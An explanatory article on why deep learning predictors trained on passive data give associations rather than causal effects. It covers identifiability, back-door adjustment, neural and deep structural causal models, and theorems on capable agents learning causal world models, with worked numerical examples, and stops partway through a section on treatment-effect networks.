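# Asking deep learning predictors causal questions: built-in causal structure, sensitivity analysis and what-if tests

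## Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of a change

A deep learning predictor is a neural network, a function with many layers of adjustable numbers, that people fit to recorded cases until it estimates an outcome well from a set of inputs. It might estimate a hotel's occupancy from its prices and the time of year, or a patient's survival from a medical chart. Causal inference, a branch of statistics, estimates how much an outcome changes when somebody changes one of its causes. Someone with a trained predictor might try to answer that causal question by editing one input and treating the change in the output as the effect the same edit would have in the world. For a price, a dose or a gene, that estimate can be badly wrong even when the predictor's forecasts are excellent.

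### One hotel, three questions

Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, uses data on hotel prices and occupancy rates to distinguish predicting an outcome from predicting the effect of a change. Hotels tend to raise their prices as they fill up, so high prices go with high occupancy in the data. A chain can therefore use the price on a competitor's website to guess how full the competitor is, and the guess will usually be good. It relies on an association, meaning a difference in the outcome between cases where an input was observed to differ.

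Suppose the chain is considering raising its prices by 5 percent every night of the year, regardless of demand. Nobody would expect this to bring in more guests, even though the correlation in the records is the same. An intervention sets a variable without regard to what would normally determine it, and the change this produces in the outcome is a causal effect.

A manager might also look back at one particular Saturday, when the hotel charged 150 euros and twenty rooms stayed empty, and wonder whether they would have filled at 120. This is a question about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular past case had one thing been different. It differs from a question about an intervention because the answer has to take into account the empty rooms, which are evidence that demand was probably weak that Saturday. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give a cleaner example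 in *Causal Inference*. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. Calling heads rather than tails has no effect on your expected winnings, but if you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you the money.

The hotel problem also occurs in real booking data. In *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner analyzed about 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels over 14 months. When they related bookings to prices with a large set of seasonal controls, the price coefficients often came out positive or very small, as if guests hardly minded paying more. They then added the prices that a revenue management company had recommended to each hotel, which reflect local events, weather, competitors' prices and many other influences on demand. With these included, they estimated that the median hotel lost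 about 1 percent of its bookings for every 3-euro increase in price. This estimate assumes that the managers knew nothing about demand that the recommendations left out. A separate comparison, over two-day windows in which a manager accepted a whole week of recommendations at once, gave a compatible result.

### Structural causal models, graphs and do(X = x)

Stating the difference exactly requires a description of how the data are generated. The standard description is the structural causal model, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines as a set of equations, one per variable, together with a probability distribution over background factors. Each equation determines its variable's value from that variable's direct causes and from the background factors, which stand for everything outside the model. The equations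 run only from cause to effect. If demand sets the price, the equation for price has demand on its right-hand side, and it cannot be rearranged to make price produce demand.

We can draw the model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The hotel's graph has arrows from demand to price, from demand to occupancy, and from price to occupancy. Demand is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the input somebody wants to change (price) and the outcome (occupancy).

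An intervention is an edit to the model. The notation do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. In the graph, this removes all arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who also arranged association, intervention and counterfactual as the three rungs of a "ladder of causation". A randomized trial makes the same edit in the real world by assigning treatment with a coin flip or a random number generator, so the usual reasons for getting the treatment no longer affect who gets it.

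Leaving every other equation alone assumes that those equations still hold after the change. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and point out that it can fail. For example, giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or report their symptoms, which would change the equation for the outcome.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a drug is associated with higher survival but causes lower survival. A quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension appears only among the resistant, and in nearly all of them. Physicians prescribe the drug to 90 percent of patients with hypertension and to 10 percent of the rest. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70 percent of the resistant and 30 percent of the others survive. In the records of this population, 74 percent of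 those who took the drug survived, against 32 percent of those who did not, a difference of 42 percentage points in the drug's favor. But 25 percent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 percent if no one were, so the drug's causal effect is to lower survival by 15 percentage points.

The records are accurate, but resistance is a confounder because it leads both to the prescription (through hypertension) and to survival. As a result, 74 percent of the people who took the drug were resistant, compared with 25 percent of the population. The counterfactual rung gives another number, which is that about 2 percent of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. No trial could measure this directly, because nobody can observe how those same patients would have fared with the drug.

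### What training by prediction error produces

Training adjusts a network's numbers so as to make its errors on recorded cases small. For numerical outcomes the usual measure is squared error, and it is easy to work out what minimizing it leads to. Write m(x) = E[Y | X = x] for the average outcome among cases whose inputs equal x. For any predictor f,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

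(The cross term drops out because Y − m(X) averages to zero at every value of X.) The first term on the right does not depend on f, and the second is zero only when f equals m. So the best possible predictor returns the expected outcome given the inputs. By a similar argument, the best predictor for a categorical outcome under the usual logarithmic loss returns the probability of each category given the inputs.

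More layers, more data and longer training can bring f closer to m, but m only describes association. It is an average over the cases that happened to have inputs x, so it also reflects whatever caused them to have those inputs. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) argues that, for time-series forecasting networks of any architecture, differences in the output of a best predictor for passively collected data equal the causal effect plus a confounding term. The confounding term vanishes if the predictor's other inputs account for the confounding, but they may not.

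### A running example

Three variables are enough to see all of this in numbers. Let Z be a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), and let

X = Z + noise,
Y = X + 2Z + noise,

where both noises have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of Z and of each other. In hotel terms Z could be demand, X the price and Y some outcome that demand pushes up, except that here X also raises Y a little. The network sees X and Y. Z is hidden.

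The intervention do(X = x) replaces the first equation with X = x and leaves the distribution of Z unchanged, with mean 0. The second equation then gives Y an average of x + 2·0 = x. Raising X by one unit therefore raises Y by one unit on average, so the causal effect of X on Y is 1.

A predictor trained on records of X and Y learns a slope of 2 instead. The variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with Z is 1. The covariance of X with Y is the variance of X plus twice the covariance of X with Z, or 2 + 2 = 4. The slope of Y on X is this covariance divided by the variance of X, or 4/2 = 2. If both noises are also normal, as we assume from here on, the conditional expectation is exactly E[Y | X = x] = 2x, and a network with enough data and capacity will learn it.

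Where does the additional 1 come from? A case with a higher X is also, on average, a case with a higher Z. Each extra unit of X goes with half a unit more of Z, the covariance of 1 divided by the variance of 2, and each unit of Z adds 2 to Y. In general, if the true effect of X is β and the coefficient of the hidden cause is γ, the slope in the data is

β + γ · Cov(Z, X)/Var(X),

which here is 1 + 2 · 1/2 = 2. Bai derives the same expression for a least-squares forecaster that has to fill in the future of the confounder from the planned values of X. The formula also shows when the difference disappears: either Z has no influence on Y, or Z and X are uncorrelated, as they would be in an experiment that set X at random.

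A careful check on held-out data would favor the predictor with the wrong causal effect. On fresh cases from the same source, the predictor 2X has a mean squared error of 3, while the predictor X, which has the correct causal effect, has an error of 5. Athey makes this point about prices and sales. A model with the true effect of price fits an ordinary test set worse than one without it, and its advantage appears only when the firm changes its prices. In the running example, if someone sets X at random, independently of Z and with the same variance as before, the error of the predictor 2X rises to 7 and that of X stays at 5.

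The equations can also be used to compute counterfactuals for individual cases. If a recorded case has X = 1 and Y = 4, the second equation implies that everything other than X contributed 3 to Y. This case would therefore have had Y = 3 if X had been 0, whereas the average of Y under do(X = 0) is 0. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, describe the general calculation in three steps: infer the noise from what happened, make the intervention, and run the equations again with the same noise. These steps require the equations, which a trained predictor does not provide.

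### When the difference matters

If nobody changes X, the slope of 2 predicts Y better than the causal effect does. Someone who learns that X is one unit higher in a new case should expect Y to be two units higher. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of boxers, who typically do not wear glasses. Boxing is a reliable sign of reasonable eyesight, even though boxing classes do not improve anyone's vision.

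Forecasts of this kind can also guide decisions that don't work by changing the inputs. Athey gives the example of hip replacements for elderly patients. If a patient's characteristics make it nearly certain that he will die within the year, the operation is not worth its pain and cost, and one can conclude this without knowing what will cause his death. But she also warns that the people most at risk are not always those a treatment would help most. She notes that, as of 2017, Facebook's tool for advertisers optimized for clicks rather than for the effect of showing the advertisement.

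Even pure forecasting depends on the future resembling the past. Athey imagines a classifier that has learned to treat pianos as a sign of cats, because for some years more videos showed cats with pianos than dogs. A fad for piano-playing dogs would make the classifier less accurate, even if no one deliberately intervened on its inputs.

The problem is more serious when the user intends to act on X. Bai describes planners who give a forecasting model the price schedule, dosing plan or machine setting they intend to apply, then compare the forecast with the one for a different plan. In medicine the bias can run in either direction. If doctors reserve an intensive treatment for their sickest patients, for example, a useful treatment looks harmful in the records. For public policy, *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) discusses the old observation that the parts of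 Europe with more storks have higher birth rates. A network could predict births from storks quite well, but a government that read its output as the effect of storks would wrongly expect importing them to raise the birth rate.

Scientific explanation also requires predicting the effect of a change, even when nobody plans to make one. A biologist who asks which genes drive a disease wants to know what would happen if a gene were different. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, argues that methods for explaining a predictor reveal how it uses correlations, and that this is as true of simple, fully readable models as of opaque ones. In the running example, one could read the formula 2X off the model and still not know the effect.

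### Two procedures called sensitivity analysis

Researchers use "sensitivity analysis" for two procedures that have little in common, and their results are easy to confuse.

Input sensitivity analysis measures how a predictor's output changes when its inputs vary. An analyst changes X slightly, or sweeps it through its range, and records the network's output. In the running example, the network's sensitivity to X is 2. This value correctly describes the network, and anyone with access to the network can verify it without knowing anything about Z.

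Confounding sensitivity analysis starts from a causal conclusion and measures how strong a hidden confounder must be to change it. Wang and colleagues use the term in this sense when they list sensitivity analyses among the ways to assess unmeasured confounding. In the running example, the analysis could measure how strong a hidden cause would have to be for the whole slope of 2 to be spurious. The squared correlation between X and Y is 8/11. If X had no effect on Y and a single hidden cause, acting linearly, produced all of that correlation, the cause would have to account for at least 8/11 of the variance of X, or about 73 percent. Z accounts for 50 percent. Judging whether so strong a cause is plausible requires knowledge of the subject matter, which probing the network can't provide.

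### The order of work

Anyone who needs a causal effect from a predictor, or has to judge one that somebody else has read off it, would do well to check that the effect is identifiable before turning to the network. An effect is identifiable if the observed data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If it is, the next step is to get the causal structure into the network by using a graph that experts already know, learning one from the data, or training on many simulated causal models. Where none of this is possible, they can still probe the existing predictor, first by measuring how its output responds to each input and then with what-if queries, which run it on altered inputs and treat the change in output as an effect. Tests on simulated systems whose true effects are known give some idea of how far to trust such readings. The next step is to bound how much a hidden common cause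 could change the answer, and the last, where possible, is to compare the answer with what happens when someone actually changes X.

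## Checking whether the data can settle the question

An analyst who has only the records of X and Y from the running example will find a slope of 2, although the effect of X is 1. Before training anything, she can find out whether more records or a better network could correct the error by checking whether the effect is identifiable.

An effect is identifiable under a set of assumptions if all causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data have the same effect. Equivalently, as Stith and colleagues point out, the effect must be a function of the observed distribution alone. To show that an effect is not identifiable, one only needs to find two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution but have different effects. The definition assumes unlimited records, so an identifiable effect may still be hard to estimate from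 a small dataset. But if an effect is not identifiable, collecting more records of the same variables will not determine it.

### A twin with no effect

For the running example, such a second model is easy to write down. Let Z again be a hidden standard normal variable, and let

X = 1.25Z + noise of variance 0.4375,
Y = 3.2Z + noise of variance 0.76,

with both noises normal and independent of Z and of each other. X does not appear in the equation for Y, so setting X from outside does nothing to Y. The causal effect is 0. But the records have

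Var(X) = 1.25² + 0.4375 = 2,
Var(Y) = 3.2² + 0.76 = 11,
Cov(X, Y) = 1.25 · 3.2 = 4.

In the original model, X also has variance 2 and covariance 4 with Y. Substituting X = Z + noise into Y = X + 2Z + noise gives Y = 3Z plus two noise terms of variance 1, so Y has variance 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. Because X and Y are jointly normal with mean 0, these three numbers determine their joint distribution, so the two models produce records with the same distribution.

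The best predictor is therefore 2x in both cases, with the same mean squared error of 3. A larger network would only approximate 2x more closely. Inspecting the network's weights or its responses to altered inputs would not help either, because training on records from either model produces the same networks with the same probabilities. Any method that uses only the records and the network will give the same answer for both models, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

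An effect of 3 is also possible. If X = Z + noise, as in the original model, and Y = 3X − 2Z + noise, with both noises of variance 1, the variances are again 2 and 11 and the covariance is 4. Any effect β can fit the data. Let X = aZ + noise, with a² slightly below 2 and enough noise to give X a variance of 2, and let Y = βX + γZ + noise, with γ = (4 − 2β)/a. The covariance of X and Y is then 2β + γa = 4. For Y to have variance 11, its noise must have variance 3 + 2(β − 2)² − γ², which approaches 3 as a² approaches 2, so a suitable a always exists. Y could even cause X, with X = (4/11)Y + noise of variance 6/11 and no hidden cause.

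### The causal hierarchy theorem

This problem also arises outside normal distributions. In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one rung of Pearl's ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual) leaves some questions on the rungs above it unanswered. Answering a question about interventions therefore requires knowledge about interventions, a principle summed up in a slogan associated with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". That knowledge can come from experiments or from assumptions about the causal structure.

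"Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from all models over the same variables, using any smooth distribution, has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. If X is a coin flip and Y copies X, for example, the results of experiments determine every counterfactual. For the step from association to intervention, Bareinboim and colleagues show that every model has a counterpart with the same observed distribution but different effects, so there are no exceptions.

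If the observed variables depend on each other, the proof builds a counterpart in which a single hidden cause drives all of them and none affects any other. The twin above is nearly such a model, with separate noises added. If the observed variables are independent, the counterpart contains an effect that the records do not show. Suppose half of all patients get a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The treatment may do nothing. But it is also possible that a quarter of all patients would recover only if treated, and that none of these patients get it. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent.

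The theorem implies that causal inference from observational data must rest on some assumption beyond the data. Such inference is still possible, as the paper states explicitly, but it requires assumptions that are strong enough to determine the effect and that someone has good reason to believe.

### Why a more expressive network does not help

Neural networks with enough capacity can approximate practically any function, but this does not guarantee that they can learn the true causal model. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) separates what a network can represent from what it can learn, using neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks (the next section covers their practical use). Xia, Lee and colleagues proved that for every structural causal model whose observed variables take finitely many values, some neural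 causal model reproduces all of its associations, intervention effects and counterfactuals exactly.

However, they also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still holds for these models. For almost every true model, there are neural models that match the observed distribution perfectly but give different answers about interventions. The correct weights exist, but training on the records does not favor them over other weights that fit equally well. Xia and colleagues list the effect as not identifiable in several graphs, including the "bow" graph of the running example, in which X affects Y and a hidden cause affects both.

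An ordinary predictor is less suited to answering causal questions than a neural causal model, because it estimates only one conditional expectation and has no separate equations to intervene on.

### Back-door adjustment

The most common way to make an effect identifiable is to record enough variables to account for all the confounding. Pearl's back-door criterion specifies which variables are enough, given the causal graph. A set S of recorded variables satisfies the criterion for the effect of X on Y if

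- no variable in S is a direct or indirect effect of X, and
- S blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

A path here is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. S blocks a path if the path passes through a member of S at which two arrowheads do not meet. S also blocks it if two arrowheads do meet at some variable on the path, and neither that variable nor any of its effects is in S. A set that satisfies the criterion is an adjustment set, and the effect follows from the adjustment formula:

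P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) · P(S = s),

where the sum runs over all values s (for continuous variables it becomes an integral). For average outcomes, the formula becomes

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, S = s] · P(S = s).

The ordinary conditional expectation E[Y | X = x] has the same form as the adjustment formula, but weights each s by how common it is among cases with X = x rather than in the whole population.

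If someone had recorded Z in the running example, a predictor trained on both X and Z would learn x + 2z. Z has mean 0 in the population, so averaging over it gives x, which is the right answer. The predictor without Z in effect used the average of Z among cases with X = x, which is x/2. In the twin, a predictor trained on both inputs would learn 3.2z, which averages to 0, also the right answer. Recording Z would therefore make it possible to distinguish the two models, which no amount of data on X and Y alone could do.

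It is not always necessary to measure the confounder itself. In the invented drug example, the confounder is natural resistance to the disease, but the back-door path runs from the drug to hypertension to resistance to survival, so hypertension blocks it. An analyst who had never heard of the resistance could still compare patients within each group:

| | Share of population | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
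|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Adjusted for the whole population | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The last row matches the true survival rates if everyone were treated and if no one were. The table also shows that the physicians were right to favor patients with hypertension, who benefit from the drug.

With a neural network, the analyst can train a predictor on X and S, set X to x in every record while leaving S unchanged, and average the outputs. The choice of S matters more here than in forecasting. People building forecasting models usually include every column that lowers the error, but some of these columns may be effects of X. Suppose a higher price reduces a hotel's occupancy by reducing the number of inquiries. Including the number of inquiries as an input would improve the network's forecasts but worsen its estimate of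 the price effect, because the predicted occupancy could hardly change when the analyst changes the price and holds inquiries fixed.

Some effects are identifiable even when no adjustment set is available, for instance when X affects Y only through a recorded intermediate variable that shares no hidden causes with either of them. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(X = x), covers these cases too. Stith and colleagues note that it is complete, which means the rules lead to a formula for every effect that a graph makes identifiable.

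### Overlap, and what data can test

The adjustment formula requires an estimate of the outcome for every combination of x and s. This is possible only with overlap, meaning that P(X = x | S = s) is greater than zero for every value x being compared and every s that occurs in the population. The drug example meets this condition because both groups contain treated and untreated patients. If physicians treated everyone with hypertension, the records would contain no information about how those patients fare without the drug.

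A neural network will return a number even for a combination of inputs that never occurs in the data. If a hotel has never charged less than 200 euros on New Year's Eve, the prediction for a price of 100 that night will depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Low error on held-out records doesn't show whether this prediction is accurate, because those records don't contain such nights either.

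Overlap is the assumption that data can test most directly. If S has only a few categories, the analyst can count how often each value of X occurs in each category. When S has many variables, hardly any two cases are alike, so she can instead fit a model that predicts X from S and look for cases where some value of X has a predicted probability close to zero.

Data cannot similarly confirm that S accounts for all the confounding. Stith and colleagues call this assumption untestable in practice, and the twin illustrates the problem. An analyst who assumed that X and Y had no common cause would find no evidence against this in the records, whichever model had produced them.

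An analyst can sometimes use data to refute a causal graph, because many graphs imply that certain variables are independent given the values of others. But different graphs can imply the same independences. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y with the reversed chain, in which Y affects Z and Z affects X. The only independence either chain implies is between X and Y given Z. Suppose all three variables are binary, the first variable in each chain is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each link copies its input correctly 90 percent of the time. The two chains then produce records with the same distribution, but setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 82 percent in the original chain and 50 percent in the reversed one.

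The formula also assumes that one case's treatment does not affect another case's outcome, and that "treatment" means the same thing in every case. Hotels in the same town probably violate the first assumption, since a price cut at one draws guests from the others. Judging such assumptions, like judging whether S is sufficient, mostly requires knowing how the data came about.

### Do capable systems have to learn causal models?

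However, a sufficiently capable network may acquire a causal model even if nobody builds one in, because a system that copes well with many kinds of change must somehow take into account what causes what. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind make versions of this argument precise.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that observes some variables of its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The decision may be a forecast, with the payoff depending on its accuracy. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best achievable. The theorem makes these main assumptions:

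- The agent has low regret after any "local" intervention on any variable of the environment, including variables it cannot observe, and after any random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or shifting it by a constant.
- The agent receives a description of the intervention as an input.
- The decision does not affect the variables that, together with it, determine the payoff.
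- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

An optimal agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. As with the causal hierarchy theorem, this holds for almost all environments. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model. This model may omit weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

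The proof extracts the model by querying the agent. Suppose one decision is best after intervention A and another after intervention B. If someone carries out A with probability q and B otherwise, the best decision changes at some value of q. That value depends on the probabilities in the environment, so finding it gives an equation for them, and enough queries determine them all.

The running example shows how much the assumption of low regret contributes. Suppose the agent has to forecast Y after being told that X has been set to x from outside. The best forecast is x in the original model and 0 in the twin. An agent with low regret must therefore output something close to the causal effect, so we can read the effect off its answers. This doesn't explain how the agent could have arrived at the right answer.

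A predictor could not have learned which model is right from passive records of X and Y alone, since these are the same in both models. The best compromise between the original and the twin would be to forecast x/2, which would be wrong by half of x in each. Models with arbitrarily large effects also fit the records, so no forecasting rule can have low regret in all of them. Richens and Everitt similarly point out that the joint distribution of a classifier's features and labels does not generally show which causes which. They conclude that if the training data do not identify the causal model, an agent cannot learn it and so cannot generalize in the required way.

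The theorem therefore implies that a predictor trained on passive data would contain a causal model if it had low regret under all these interventions. Low error on held-out records is evidence only about how the predictor performs without any intervention. The theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, and together they give a reason to expect that a predictor trained on passive data will fail under some interventions when those data don't determine the effects.

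An Alignment Forum post, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, raises two objections. The first is that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem is told about the intervention directly. Richens and Everitt had argued in their paper that this makes the result stronger, because adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, and any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. Their argument for necessity is sound, but it does not make the required level of robustness any more realistic. The second objection is to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model by querying the agent, but not that the agent uses such a model internally. This matters to anyone who hopes to find the causal model by inspecting a network's components.

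### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to interventions with the ability to achieve many goals. Their environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can reach and observe fully, and its rules do not change over time. The agent must achieve sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success probability at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

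√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.01 at n = 5,001. Even an agent with δ = 0.5 has a bound of about 0.14 at n = 51.

This proof also works by querying the agent. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability. With its first action, the agent must commit to one of two goals, either that the door will open at most k times in the next 100 presses or that it will open more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If its choice switches at around k = 30, the door opens about 30 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step need no such model, since their choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities.

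This setting differs from that of a passively trained predictor in two ways. The agent observes the full state, so there are no hidden confounders, and its knowledge is about the consequences of its own actions. In the paper's experiments, the agents learned from sequences of randomly chosen actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, so their training data amounted to a randomized experiment. A hotel's records, by contrast, come from managers who set prices in response to demand. The recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

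The recovered model also contains limited causal information. Richens and colleagues note that if a state consists of two variables measured at the same time, the transition probabilities do not generally determine which affects the other. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in a fixed environment.

Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result of Richens and Everitt to agents whose actions affect their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about goals to agents that act partly at random and to partially observed environments. The version for randomizing agents requires a failure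 rate δ below one half. Cifuentes also proved that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes low regret only on average over a set of test goals and allows random choices. He claims less when the agent observes only part of the state, because different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behavior on all goals of limited length. An agent with low regret must then keep a memory that distinguishes histories with different futures, but its low regret does not generally reveal the hidden dynamics.

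Nayebi also states that the recovered probabilities describe interventions only if we assume that the agent choosing an action is equivalent to setting that action from outside. Even a perfect model of these interventions does not determine counterfactuals, because it does not specify how the outcomes of different actions would be related in the same case.

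## Building a known causal graph into the network

Even if someone who knows the system can draw its causal graph, a predictor that takes every recorded variable as an input can't be used directly to find the effect of changing one of them, because other inputs may be effects of that variable. Zapata Gonzalez recommends training a separate model for each variable, with only its direct causes as inputs. If A affects Z and Z affects Y, the analyst can find how changing A affects Y by setting A, predicting Z from it, and then using the predicted Z to predict Y.

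Passing on a single predicted value is accurate only if the later equations are linear in it. If Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and Y = Z², then Y is always 1, but using the average value of Z, which is 0, gives Y = 0. In general, each model has to produce a whole distribution, so each needs a source of randomness.

### One network per equation

In the neural causal models of Xia and colleagues, the user supplies the graph, including which variables share a hidden cause. Each variable gets its own network, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and random numbers between 0 and 1. If a hidden cause affects two variables, their networks share one of the random inputs. Training adjusts all the networks until the data they generate have the same distribution as the training data.

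In the running example, when Z is recorded, one network produces X from Z and noise, and another produces Y from X, Z and noise. To compute the effect of do(X = x), the analyst replaces the network for X with the constant x, generates many cases and averages Y. Xia and colleagues proved that if an effect is identifiable from the graph, this procedure gives the right answer for any model that is consistent with the graph and matches the observed distribution, even if the learned functions and noise differ from the real ones.

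The same networks can show whether the effect is identifiable. The analyst trains two copies on the same records, adding a term to the training objective that pushes the effect up in one copy and down in the other. If both copies fit the records and give the same effect, it is identifiable; if their effects differ, the algorithm reports failure. In the running example with Z hidden, the two effects could differ by any amount, because any effect of X fits the records.

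This test is exact with unlimited data and perfect training. In practice the two copies never agree completely, so the user has to choose how small a gap counts as agreement. Xia and colleagues tried the algorithm on eight small graphs, four with an identifiable effect and four without. They reduced the weight of the additional term from 1 to 0.001 over 3,000 passes through the data. The gap slowly shrank toward zero in the identifiable cases but grew quickly and stayed large in the others.

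They also compared neural causal models with a generative network that had no graph and treated P(y | x) as if it were P(y | do(x)). Both reproduced the records better with more data. But the network without a graph got the effect wrong in three of the four identifiable cases, and was right only in the one where P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)).

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) extends the method to scenes with varying numbers of objects, such as traffic. It trains one network for each kind of variable and reuses it for every object of that kind. Other researchers use the gap between the copies to bound effects that are not identifiable. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) reviews this approach.

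### Counterfactuals for a single case

Deep structural causal models, which Pawlowski and colleagues introduced, also use one network per equation, but they are designed to answer counterfactual questions about individual cases. The user must supply the graph and data on every variable in it, and must assume there are no hidden common causes. Training produces a function for each variable and a way to infer the noise behind a recorded value.

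Suppose that the case considered earlier, with X = 1 and Y = 4, also has Z = 1 on record. The three-step calculation outlined earlier then goes as follows:

1. Abduction: infer the noise. The equation Y = X + 2Z + noise becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + noise, so the noise is 1.
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = 0.
3. Prediction: run the equation for Y again with the same Z and the same noise, which gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

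The outcome would have been 3, as before. By comparison, the average outcome under do(X = 0) among cases with Z = 1 is 2.

For single numbers, Pawlowski and colleagues use normalizing flows, networks that can run in reverse, so abduction is exact. Images have too many pixels for this to be practical, so the team instead trains an encoder that compresses the image into an approximate version of its noise, and keeps whatever the compressed version fails to reproduce. In the simplest variant, the counterfactual image is the original plus the difference between the model's average images for the new and old values, which preserves fine detail. The team applied the method to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, using a graph linking age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the brain). When they raised a person's age in the model,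 the ventricles grew slightly and the brain shrank, while the pattern of folds stayed the same.

Recent work keeps the three steps but uses different networks. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) builds on large pretrained image models, and *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds a causal graph to a text-to-image model. Both assume that the noise terms of different variables are independent, which rules out hidden common causes.

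### Counterfactuals that the graph leaves open

The answer of 3 also depends on how the noise enters the equation for Y. Suppose the true equation is instead

Y = X + 2Z + noise if X is at least 0.5,
Y = X + 2Z − noise if X is below 0.5.

The noise is normal with mean 0, so flipping its sign does not change its distribution. Both versions therefore produce the same records and the same results in every experiment on X and Z. But in the new version, the case with noise 1 would have had an outcome of 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 under X = 0, not 3. The counterfactual is therefore not identifiable, even though the graph is correct, Z is recorded and every intervention effect is identifiable.

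This is the gap between interventions and counterfactuals in the causal hierarchy theorem, and it affects deep structural causal models in practice. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, point out that these models are trained only to match the observed distribution, so training may produce either version. The models lack information about which outcome under one treatment goes with which outcome under another. More records or a better generative network won't supply it, because nobody ever observes the same case under both treatments.

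Additional assumptions about the equations can make the counterfactual identifiable. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman proved that this holds if the outcome is a single number and always rises (or always falls) as a single noise variable rises, whatever the values of the direct causes. A case then keeps its rank when X changes, so one whose outcome was at the 84th percentile among cases with the same Z and X = 1 would also be at the 84th percentile with X = 0. The version with the flipped sign violates this condition, because a case near the top under one value of X would be near the bottom under another.

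They proved that no such general guarantee exists for noise with several dimensions, and the noise in images has very many. A counterfactual brain scan can look convincing and still be only one of many that fit the training data equally well. Pawlowski and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals may not be unique, and suggest using a second scan of the same person some years later as an approximate check on the effect of age. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman offer a method for estimating the largest possible error in a fitted model's counterfactuals. That estimate would be worth reporting alongside the images.

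In some physical systems, there is good reason to assume that noise simply adds to the outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. To estimate where the boat would have ended up on another heading, the method takes the observed position, adds an ordinary predictor's output for the other heading, and subtracts its output for the actual one. In the running example, this gives 4 + (2 − 3) = 3. The result is exact if the disturbance is additive, and nearly exact over short time steps if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. In four simulators, the method raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent.

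The method fails when the disturbance changes the effect of the action, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command. It also requires the difference between the predictions for two actions to be a causal effect, so the recorded inputs must account for all confounding between the action and the outcome.

### Separate outputs for each treatment

Many users want to estimate only one effect, such as that of a drug on survival, and do not need a model of the whole system. They can use the graph just to choose an adjustment set S, then train a predictor on the treatment and S. But the treatment may be one input among hundreds, and a network trained to predict survival can give it almost no weight.

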